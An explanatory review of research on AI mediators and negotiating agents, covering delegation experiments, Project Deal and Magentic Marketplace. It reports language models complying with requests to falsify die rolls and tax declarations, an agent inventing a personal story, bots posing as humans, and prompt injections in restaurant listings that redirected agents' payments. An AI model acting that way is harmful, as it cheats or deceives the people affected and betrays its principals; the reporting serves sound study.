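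Ordinary summaries by language models represent minority opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on Americans' written opinions. In one test, each model summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well the summary represented each opinion. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought their view differed from most Americans'. The gap was about 0.02 for a question about how AI changes people's lives. It almost disappeared when the researchers used a randomly chosen group instead of people who thought they were in the minority.

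The scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges, and newer language models may do better. But the result suggests that the Habermas Machine's good treatment of minorities in groups of five may not carry over to a chatbot asked only to summarise a large debate. Such a summary may give the minority no chance to influence the text, while the machine gives it two, through a simulated election and a round of criticism.

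A mediator can also speak up for a minority that disagrees with more powerful members of a group. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people. When an AI generated its own counterarguments, participants were more satisfied and the discussions were more balanced. When the AI instead passed on messages from minority members, those members participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

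### Bias in the models

An AI mediator can follow fair instructions and still represent some people less accurately than others. In the Habermas Machine, each participant has one vote in the simulated election, but a model casts it by predicting how they would rank the statements. If the prediction is wrong, the vote may go to a statement the person dislikes. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

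Models also have leanings. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested four models on issues without a clear consensus and found that the models strongly favoured their preferred side when judging or taking part in debates. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to express values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A mediator with such leanings might rate one side's demands as more reasonable, though these studies did not involve mediation.

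The Habermas Machine's developers looked for this kind of effect among their 200 representative participants. When the machine's statements leaned towards one side, the groups were not significantly more likely to move that way (*p* = .15). This is somewhat reassuring, though the test could have missed a modest effect. Outside raters also thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion.

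The parties' own judgments may not show whether a mediator is fair. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people considered a chatbot unbiased when it agreed with them and biased when it disagreed, although the two versions were equally biased in opposite directions. A mediator that flattered each side in private might therefore seem fair to both.

Hale and Gratch acknowledge the risk of bias but did not test whether their AI favoured one side. Researchers could test this directly by giving a mediator the same dispute many times, swapping only the parties' names, dialects or nationalities, and comparing the deals it proposed. Human mediators should take the same test, since they have biases too.

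Fair treatment can also require knowledge that isn't in the messages. Cho and colleagues interviewed 14 Wikipedia editors about disputes there and found that AI summaries often left out details the editors considered important, such as those specific to their community. A mediator who doesn't know a community's rules might treat a serious breach as an ordinary difference of opinion.

### Whether people would take part

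Many people may not want an AI mediator. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) calls this reluctance an "AI penalty". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The respondents did not see any AI-written statements, so they might have changed their minds after trying it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew an algorithm wrote the statements and often said they liked the process, but they had already agreed to take part.

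If reluctant people stay away, even a mediator that treats every participant equally will produce a one-sided result. Those who take part have to spend time reading statements and writing replies. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that this time commitment limits how far the Habermas Machine can grow, however fast the AI works, and proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. That would save people time, but they would have to trust both a personal agent to express their views and a shared mediator to weigh them.

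## How people behave when a machine acts for them

Someone who sends an AI agent into a negotiation has to decide how it should behave, usually before knowing what the other side will do. Some businesses already do this. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) mentions AI agents from the company Pactum, which negotiate with suppliers for Walmart and close deals in days instead of the usual weeks.

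Instructing a machine in advance might make people treat strangers better, because they decide calmly, before anyone has provoked them. It might also make them treat strangers worse, because the machine does the unpleasant part. Experiments have found both effects.

### Fairer offers and fewer deals

*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports an experiment in which 197 Americans each divided 20 lottery tickets with a stranger. In the ultimatum game, if the stranger refused the offer, neither side got anything. In a second game, a stranger who refused got nothing, but the participant kept their share. Some participants made their offers directly, and others entered them as instructions to a computer agent, which passed them on. Participants did not know that the strangers were really a computer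 script.

Participants offered an average of 7.2 tickets through an agent and 6.4 directly. The difference was statistically significant but small, and using an agent explained about 2% of the variation that other factors left unexplained (partial η² = 0.021). Offers depended much more on whether a refusal could hurt the participant, averaging 8.3 tickets when it could and 5.3 when it couldn't.

In a second experiment, 198 people received the offers, which were always just two or three tickets out of 20. People who decided on the spot accepted 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those who told an agent in advance which offers to accept. De Melo and colleagues count a refusal as fair behaviour because it upholds the norm of an even split, but every refusal in the ultimatum game also destroys all 20 tickets.

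The same firmness led to more impasses in a longer negotiation, in which 96 participants played a seller of mobile phones against a scripted buyer who conceded almost nothing. Those who negotiated directly reached a deal 44% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had trained an agent on example offers. In the last round, the agents demanded an average of 484 points out of a possible 760, while the people demanded 307. An agent with principled instructions may therefore be generous to a stranger but also reject an unfair deal that the person it represents would have accepted when negotiating directly.

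The machine may have had little to do with these effects. In another experiment, 300 people again received unfair offers, and one group listed in advance which offers they would accept, without using an agent. This group accepted 46% of the time, compared with 45% for people who instructed an agent and 60% for people who decided on the spot.

### Deciding before the moment comes

De Melo and colleagues suggest that planning ahead makes people think about the general case. A responder offered three tickets compares three tickets with none, but one who must answer in advance for every offer from 0 to 20 needs a rule for which offers to accept, and the norm of an even split provides one.

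The same three researchers then studied a social dilemma in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which 96 Americans each played with three others. Whenever their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half made the choice in the moment, and half programmed a self-driving car to make it. Over ten rounds, those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often, whether they described themselves as selfish or selfless.

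Further experiments brought the total to 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch said there that the team had expected programming to make people more selfish, as earlier work on human go-betweens had suggested. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that, in the second experiment, people who were programming cooperated more because short-term rewards mattered less to them. For example, someone programming a car beforehand doesn't feel the heat that a driver feels while waiting at a red light.

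Another explanation is that delegation commits people to their decisions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it this way, because a player who has handed over control can't change course in anger at what others do. Commitment can't fully explain the self-driving car results, since people still cooperated more when they could revise their instructions at any time. Planning ahead seems to help even when the plan isn't binding.

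*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a study of Chinese participants, also found more cooperation when people programmed a vehicle in advance. When participants could change a default setting, a more cooperative default led to more cooperation at the end. A manufacturer's choice of default could therefore make its customers more or less considerate.

Good intentions may also change with experience. De Melo and colleagues found that personal experience influences how people program their machines. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) found that dealing with an artificial agent can change, often dramatically, which negotiating tactics people endorse for a representative. Someone whose agent negotiates fairly but keeps getting poor deals might give it different instructions next time.

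### When a group has to reach a target

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested delegation in a game that resembles action on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

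A player who gives 2 units every round ends with 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. The group does better by reaching the target, but each player would like the others to pay for it.

Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them, and others set an agent's rules themselves. The ready-made agents included one that never gave, one that always gave 4 and one that gave only if others were giving enough. Participants saw them labelled with letters rather than names, which might have made some sound nicer than others.

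Groups of agents reached the target in 20 of 23 games. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people playing for themselves reached it in 8 of 12. With so few games, a gap at least this large in favour of delegation would occur by chance about one time in six even if delegation made no difference.

In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment with 460 people in groups of four. The target was 80 units, so a fair share was still 20 each, but missing it now carried only a 50% risk of losing everything. Someone who gave nothing would now keep 0.5 × 40 = 20 units on average if the group missed the target, the same as someone who gave a fair share in a group that met it. Some groups could give 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and others could give any whole number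 from 0 to 4.

| Experiment | People playing themselves reached the target | Agents reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, groups of six | 8 of 12 (67%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| 2025, groups of four, first game | 37 of 44 (84%) | 42 of 71 (59%) |

This time the agents did worse, mainly in the groups with five choices per round. In those, groups of agents succeeded about half the time, compared with 91% for people playing without agents. With three choices, there was no significant difference.

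People who delegated were more likely to contribute in any given round, so selfishness doesn't explain why their agents failed. But people who played for themselves could watch the fund and adjust, whereas agents kept to their instructions even when these no longer suited the situation. Some groups of agents overshot the target and others fell short. In one condition, the agents' funds averaged 79.85 in a second game, almost exactly the target of 80, but the groups below the target still failed.

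Delegation also made the results less equal in both experiments. Suppose that in a group of six, three agents give 4 every round and three give nothing. The fund reaches 120 in the tenth round and the group succeeds, but the three players whose agents gave nothing end with 40 each, while the other three end with nothing.

Delegation made people more persistent after a failure. Terrucha and colleagues had the same groups play an unannounced second game and let delegators reprogram their agents first. Delegators whose group had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose group had succeeded. Among people who played for themselves, groups that had failed contributed less to the fund in the second game than groups that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegators decide in a "cold" state and may see a low contribution as a mistake in someone's program, while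 a person watching each round is more likely to feel betrayed.

Most participants in the 2022 experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had set their agent's rules were more willing to delegate again. People may therefore refuse to delegate even when it would help them.

### Asking a machine to cheat

In the games so far, people decided how to treat other players. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a simpler task to study whether people would lie for money. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

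The 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | What to report for each roll | 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | What to report for each number on the die | about 75% |
| A machine trained on example data | Which of three sets of past reports to train it on | about 50% |
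| A machine with a broad goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Under explicit rules, a participant who wanted extra money had to write down the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a one. A participant using the dial could turn it towards profit and leave the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating easier on the conscience, because people never have to spell out what they are asking for.

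The dial may exaggerate the difference. It had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a participant who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheat. But the main results were the same when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when the dial's labels referred only to how much to prioritise profit.

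In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever type of machine they were offered, so the dial did not attract more people as a way to cheat. Among those who delegated, levels of honesty were almost the same as in the first study.

Human go-betweens offer similar moral distance. De Melo and colleagues describe research by Bazerman and others on drug companies, which prefer to raise prices sharply through an intermediary. Consumers are then less angry than if the company had raised the price itself. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave money through a human delegate tended to choose the delegates who would give the least.

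### How often the machine obeys

People can instruct a language model in the same words they would use with a person. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die task, both for a human agent and for a machine. The writers described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. That is close to the level of cheating with explicit rules, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

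Language models followed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents, paid them more if they followed instructions, and gave the same instructions to four language models released in 2023 and 2024. When an instruction asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. Many of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although they earned less by doing so.

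A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. They wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The models complied less often than in the die task, but they still carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests to cheat fully.

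Delegating to machines could increase cheating even if the people delegating became no less honest. Out of 100 requests to cheat fully on the die task, human agents would stop more than half, and the models would stop about five.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness made GPT-4 refuse most requests for full cheating, but the other three models mostly complied. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting die rolls and appeared at the end of the user's own instructions. Such warnings are hard to use widely because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a rule against it. Models released since then may refuse more often, but GPT-4 was the oldest of the four, so a newer model isn't necessarily harder to misuse.

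People can also delegate dishonesty by choosing an agent with a record of dishonesty. In another study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how various agents had reported past die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

### Facing someone else's machine

People may treat others better when acting through their own agent but worse when dealing with someone else's. In the experiment with lottery tickets, participants offered 7.3 tickets to a human and 6.3 to an agent representing another person, although a person would receive the tickets either way. If the two effects add up, the 0.8 more tickets that people offered through an agent would roughly cancel the 0.9 fewer they offered to an agent. Two people who both used agents would then treat each other about as well as if they had dealt directly.

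Karpus and colleagues studied algorithm exploitation, in which people take advantage of cooperative machines. Their *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) notes that people cooperate significantly less with AI agents than with humans when they know which they are dealing with. But the study found that this exploitation does not occur in every culture, so it may depend on what people have learned to think of machines.

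De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, found that Japanese and American participants were less biased against a machine whose virtual face suggested their own ethnicity. They cooperated as much with a machine as with a human if it expressed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides had cooperated. The 2026 study that mentions Pactum found that language-model agents that acted fairly won as much cooperation as humans did, but those that acted selfishly or altruistically did not. People may take advantage of an agent that gives too freely.

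An agent could also avoid the problem by hiding that it is a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* describes an experiment in which bots that posed as humans persuaded more of their partners to cooperate, but lost some of that cooperation once they revealed that they were bots. People whose agents disclose that they are machines may therefore get worse deals than people whose agents pass for human.

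People probably often delegate to a machine when they can hide it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could let a language model make their decisions in several games. When other players couldn't tell, participants delegated 41% of the time on average, and they expected others to do the same. People's payoffs were no lower when they didn't know whether they faced a person or a model. Participants treated the model about equally well whether someone had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random, so they did not seem to hold the choice against the person.

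### Why forethought helps in some cases and not others

The experiments involved different temptations. People turn on the air conditioning on impulse because they are hot, and cut their contributions on impulse because they are angry that others have cut theirs. Deciding early removes the heat or the anger. It does little to stop people from making false reports for an extra 25 cents, because the money is just as attractive in advance.

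How people instruct a machine also affects their behavior. Köbis and colleagues assigned participants to the machines at random, so the fall in honesty from 75% to 15% is good evidence that vague instructions encourage cheating. The participants who behaved more generously in the lottery-ticket experiment had to enter the exact number of tickets their agent would offer. But explicit instructions aren't enough to prevent cheating, since people who wrote exact rules for reporting the die rolls were still less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves.

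A false die report also cost only the researchers money, while a mean offer in the ultimatum game left a particular stranger with less. This might explain why delegation led to cheating in one case and generosity in the other, although the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. Giving proposers in the ultimatum game a dial between fairness and profit would help separate the effect of vague instructions from the effect of having a particular person as the victim.

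For now, Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let principals claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. An agent could, for example, show its principal the exact offer or statement before sending it. The researchers also suggest always giving people the option to do the task themselves. After trying both, 74% of participants in the die and tax studies said they would rather do the task themselves than delegate it.

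## Marketplaces where AI agents trade for people: Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace

In the delegation experiments, an agent usually had one kind of decision to carry out, such as how many tickets to offer. Selling a used bicycle also involves advertising it, finding a buyer, haggling and knowing when to stop. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which agents did all of this for 69 of the AI company's employees, who were trading their own belongings.

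### A week without haggling in person

1. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy and what they would pay, and how their agent should behave.
2. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a personal agent, also a version of Claude, and gave each participant $100 to spend.
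3. The agents met in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software called on them at random to advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language, with no set format.
4. Nobody could step in. The agents never asked their principals to approve a price.
5. Participants met to hand over the goods that their agents had traded.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and belongings, but only one counted. Participants didn't learn which until they had seen all four sets of results and filled in a survey.

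In the real market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Each deal involved two people, so the average participant made between five and six. One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent said it needed a bicycle, and another agent offered a broken folding bike for $75. Rowan's agent made a tearful counteroffer of $55, and they settled on $65.

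A ten-minute interview leaves out a lot, and one man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home. Even so, 46% of those asked said they would pay for a similar service.

### Giving some people a weaker agent

In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The table compares the two models, adjusting for differences between people or items.

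| Outcome | Difference with Opus | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | .057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | .030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | .015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | .378 |

The price differences are averages that include expensive items, so it is better to compare them with the mean price of $20.05 than with the median of $12, which makes them look larger. They come to about 13% of the mean for sellers ($2.68) and 12% for buyers. The gap was much bigger for some items. A Haiku agent sold the folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic notes that the estimates may exaggerate Opus's bargaining skill if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

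These differences shifted money between buyers and sellers without creating any overall gain. If a seller and a buyer both switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the seller's switch raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents. Each side has a reason to pay for a better agent, but if both do, neither gains much on price and both have paid for the upgrade.

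The two extra deals per participant might be a real gain, since a deal normally benefits both sides, or they might be deals that Opus agents took from Haiku agents by getting to a buyer first. The real market had only Opus agents and closed 186 deals. The other three averaged about 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents, so there is no sign that better agents increased the total.

### Did people notice?

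Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. An average of 4 can mean either that every deal seemed fair or that unfair deals in opposite directions cancelled out.

The rankings are more informative. Participants ranked their purchases and sales from the four markets by preference, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

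Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. But with only 28 people, the figures are compatible with about 42% to 76% of users preferring the Opus result, so the study could have missed a moderate preference. People were also ranking what they ended up with, and someone who got a book she had long wanted may not care that it cost $2 more.

The disadvantage would probably be harder to spot outside an experiment. Participants could compare four outcomes, whereas the owner of the folding bike would normally see only the $38. However, people have more reason to check the price of a car than that of a bag of ping-pong balls.

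Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference to the price. Items from sellers who asked for this sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found no significant effect on the sale price. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), had a similar result. Employees in six offices each brought in a book and sent an agent to trade it for one they would like. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

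The follow-up also tested how well the agents knew what their principals wanted. Each participant ranked ten books. After a five-minute chat, agents put 61% of the possible pairs of books in the same order as their principals, compared with 50% by guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to this lack of information rather than to poor trading.

### The missing comparison

Project Deal shows that agents can run a small market. It can't show whether they led to deals that people would otherwise have avoided, because it had no comparison group of employees selling their belongings in person. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and each had $100 to spend. The agents went through more than 500 listings that a busy employee might never have read. Easier search alone could therefore explain many of the 186 deals, and a well-organised noticeboard might have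 produced some of them.

One participant, Mark, described a worry that keeps people from bargaining. He told the interviewer that among coworkers "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent let him trade without haggling face to face, but he might have traded anyway, at whatever price his colleagues suggested. The channel also showed whose agent was speaking, so a pushy agent could still have reflected badly on him. Aggressive instructions had only a weak effect, which is mildly encouraging for people like Mark, since asking for a friendly agent didn't seem to lead to worse deals.

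A proper test would randomly assign colleagues to sell in person, by typing their own messages, or through an agent. It would have to count the items people chose not to offer as well as those they sold, as Gago counted the negotiations people skipped.

### People and machines in the same game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did include a human comparison group, in a much simpler market. In groups of three, 216 people in the United States traded coloured chips. Everyone started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had a secret value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns proposing trades, three times each. Each participant played two games and received their gains from one of them as a bonus.

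Qian and colleagues then replayed the same games with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents, which are statistical programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent estimates the value of other players' chips from the trades those players accept or refuse, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible joint gains, and groups using the language model GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across the three versions of the game, Bayesian agents achieved 74–80%, and another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, achieved 42–45%.

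People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. Suppose Ruth values a blue chip at 20 cents and Omar values it at 90 cents. The table shows three offers Ruth could make for the same eight chips.

| Ruth's offer | Ruth gains | Omar gains | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blue for 8 green | $2.40 | $3.20 | $5.60 |
| 8 blue for 4 green | $0.40 | $5.20 | $5.60 |
| 8 blue for 10 green | $3.40 | $2.20 | $5.60 |

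People tended to make offers like the first, with equal numbers of chips on each side, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The language models tended to make offers like the second, often asking for few chips in return, and some of their offers would have left them worse off. Bayesian agents tended to make offers like the third, which other players often refused.

If every player is equally generous, the concessions roughly cancel out. They would not cancel out against a tougher opponent, but Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so people never faced machines. The two language models also date from May 2024. Because every participant had to take a turn, the experiment can't show whether agents attract people who would rather not bargain. It does show that people who bargain for themselves don't necessarily find more joint gains than a general-purpose language model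 does.

### Stronger models and larger shares

Later models bargain better. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school negotiation cases to compare more than 25,000 sessions between agents with 167 sessions between people at an elite business school. It found that the leading models negotiated as well as MBA students.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain deals, shows most clearly what happens when a strong model negotiates with a weak one. It paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and had each model play both roles.

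| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |

In either role, the stronger model earned about $250 more than the weaker one, while the total gains hardly changed. As in Project Deal, the stronger model mostly took a larger share of the same gains.

The advantage of having a stronger agent depends on the setting. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes simulated consumer sales in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Agents sometimes failed even when the other agent was no stronger. One agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that usually sold for $1,000, although its buyer hoped to spend $500.

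Good instructions may matter more than Project Deal suggests. MIT Sloan describes a tournament in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports that the results of the tournament's 180,000 negotiations followed some classic principles of human negotiation, but that some tactics were peculiar to AI agents. Qian and colleagues cite an experimental marketplace where results varied more when people wrote prompts for their own agents than when people negotiated directly. A tournament entrant who designs a whole strategy gives an agent much more guidance than an employee who tells an interviewer to bid low.

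Even recent models can fail to benefit from knowing more than the other side, which could remove one of the main reasons for using a go-between. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in sales where one side knew more than the other. The better-informed side got less of the gains with all five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, although economic theory predicts that it will get more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found something similar when agents learned the other side's priorities. Sellers' agents understood what the buyer wanted, but used this knowledge to make concessions without asking for anything in return. Joint gains rose, and the buyer received most of the increase.

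A person who worries that an offer will give something away would not be safer with such an agent. It might be excellent at finding a deal that suits both sides but poor at protecting that person's share.

### A simulated town of restaurants and customers

Most of these studies pair one agent with another. In a real market, an agent must also decide whom to approach and when to stop looking. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Microsoft, built a simulated market to study the whole process.

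In the larger version, 100 customers each want a meal from one of 300 Mexican restaurants. A customer might ask for crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches a directory and messages some of the restaurants. The restaurants' agents answer questions and propose orders with prices, and her agent pays for the one it chooses. A second set of simulations uses building contractors instead of restaurants.

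Customer *i* gains from purchase *j*

gain = *V*ᵢ × *F*ᵢⱼ − *P*ⱼ

where *P* is the price and *V* is the value of a suitable meal, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the dishes. *F* is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If the dishes cost $12 on average, a suitable meal is worth $24. Buying it for $11 gains the customer $13. Paying $9 at a restaurant without live music loses her $9, however good the flautas are. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains over all the customers.

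When the directory gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. When agents had to write their own searches, the leading models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant serving the right dishes without checking its seating or music. This supports the idea that agents can save customers the trouble of asking questions. But the experiment compared agents with simple rules, so it doesn't show how human shoppers would have done.

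### More choice and worse decisions

Customers in the simulation did worse when their agents had more restaurants to choose from, although more choice should have left them at least as well off. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 could probably do better than this, because Bansal and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning.

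Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to talk to more unsuitable restaurants, some of which reply before the suitable ones do.

In tests with three proposals, every model chose the first to arrive 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Software comparing three messages rarely loses much by waiting, so it has little reason to take the first acceptable offer. If agents do so anyway, a restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food.

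Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents. Their descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants or prompt injections, which are hidden commands meant to override an agent's instructions. One injection told customers' agents to choose a particular restaurant regardless of what else they found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the manipulative business after a prompt injection. But Sonnet 4.5 had another weakness, as it was among the models that accepted the first proposal every time in some tests.

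These results describe models available in 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Later work suggests that the order of options remains a problem. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents published in September, measures a model's preferences only after checking that the model isn't just picking by order. In October, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reported a strong bias towards options that came first and measured how much more a seller could charge by adding a marketing cue to a product's description. The agents responded to some cues and not others, in a pattern that only partly resembled that of human shoppers, so advice that protects people from advertising may not protect their agents.

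Customers might not catch these mistakes. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026), which draws on the Magentic work, warns that recommendations that look good can make people less inclined to explore other options. A customer who stops looking may not find out that a better option existed, just as the bicycle's owner may not have known she could get more than $38.

### Disclosure

One response to unequal agents is to tell people about them. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the consumer-sales study, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more open about their use of AI, and that this might require new policy.

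After each sale, a marketplace could tell people what similar items had sold for. It has a record of every price, so it can detect a gap that no single user could. Disclosing that a seller uses an agent, or even which model the agent runs on, doesn't tell a buyer how much she is overpaying. That disclosure may also help the stronger side, because an agent can hold out for more if it can identify a weak opponent. Price comparisons would work better for phones than for one-off items such as a hand-painted cardboard pumpkin, and a company that sold both the marketplace and the agents might not want customers to know how much its cheaper agent was costing them.

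The risk of overcharging also depends on what the parties disclose. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) mathematically models a seller and a buyer who both delegate to agents. In the model, the buyer is safer from overcharging if the seller's agent can prove that it followed a rule limiting its prices, but the agent has a better excuse for a high price if it can prove that its data showed the buyer would value the product highly.

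### A common standard

A marketplace could admit only agents that pass a test, such as staying within a budget or comparing three offers before accepting one. This would exclude the agent that paid $900 for the iPhone. It would do less to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal, because the Haiku agents there followed instructions and closed deals that people rated as fair. Agents like these could pass the test, and the best agents would keep their advantage over them.

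A stricter standard could require agents to bargain fairly, for example by splitting the gains equally. Xie shows how this can backfire when the two agents have different information. Suppose a product costs the seller $40. The buyer's agent believes it is worth $70 to the buyer, so an equal split of the $30 gain means a price of $55. The seller's agent has other data and believes it is worth $100 to the buyer, so its equal split means a price of $70. Both agents insist on an equal split and fail to reach a deal, even though any price between $40 and $70 would benefit both sides if the buyer's agent is right.

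Professional ethics might provide a more flexible model. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. But customers may not want a considerate agent if a rival company offers one that gets them a better price. The experiments on delegated cheating also showed that some people would be glad to leave the details to a less scrupulous agent.

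### The same agent for everyone, or less bargaining

Everyone could have an equally good model, as in Project Deal's all-Opus markets, but somebody would have to pay for the better models. People who told their agents more would also still have an advantage.

One agent could even serve both sides of a trade. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users sharing something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a personal agent than when one agent served everyone. But people ordering dinner together mostly want the same thing, while a buyer and a seller want opposite prices. Both would also have to trust the shared agent with the price limit they most want to hide.

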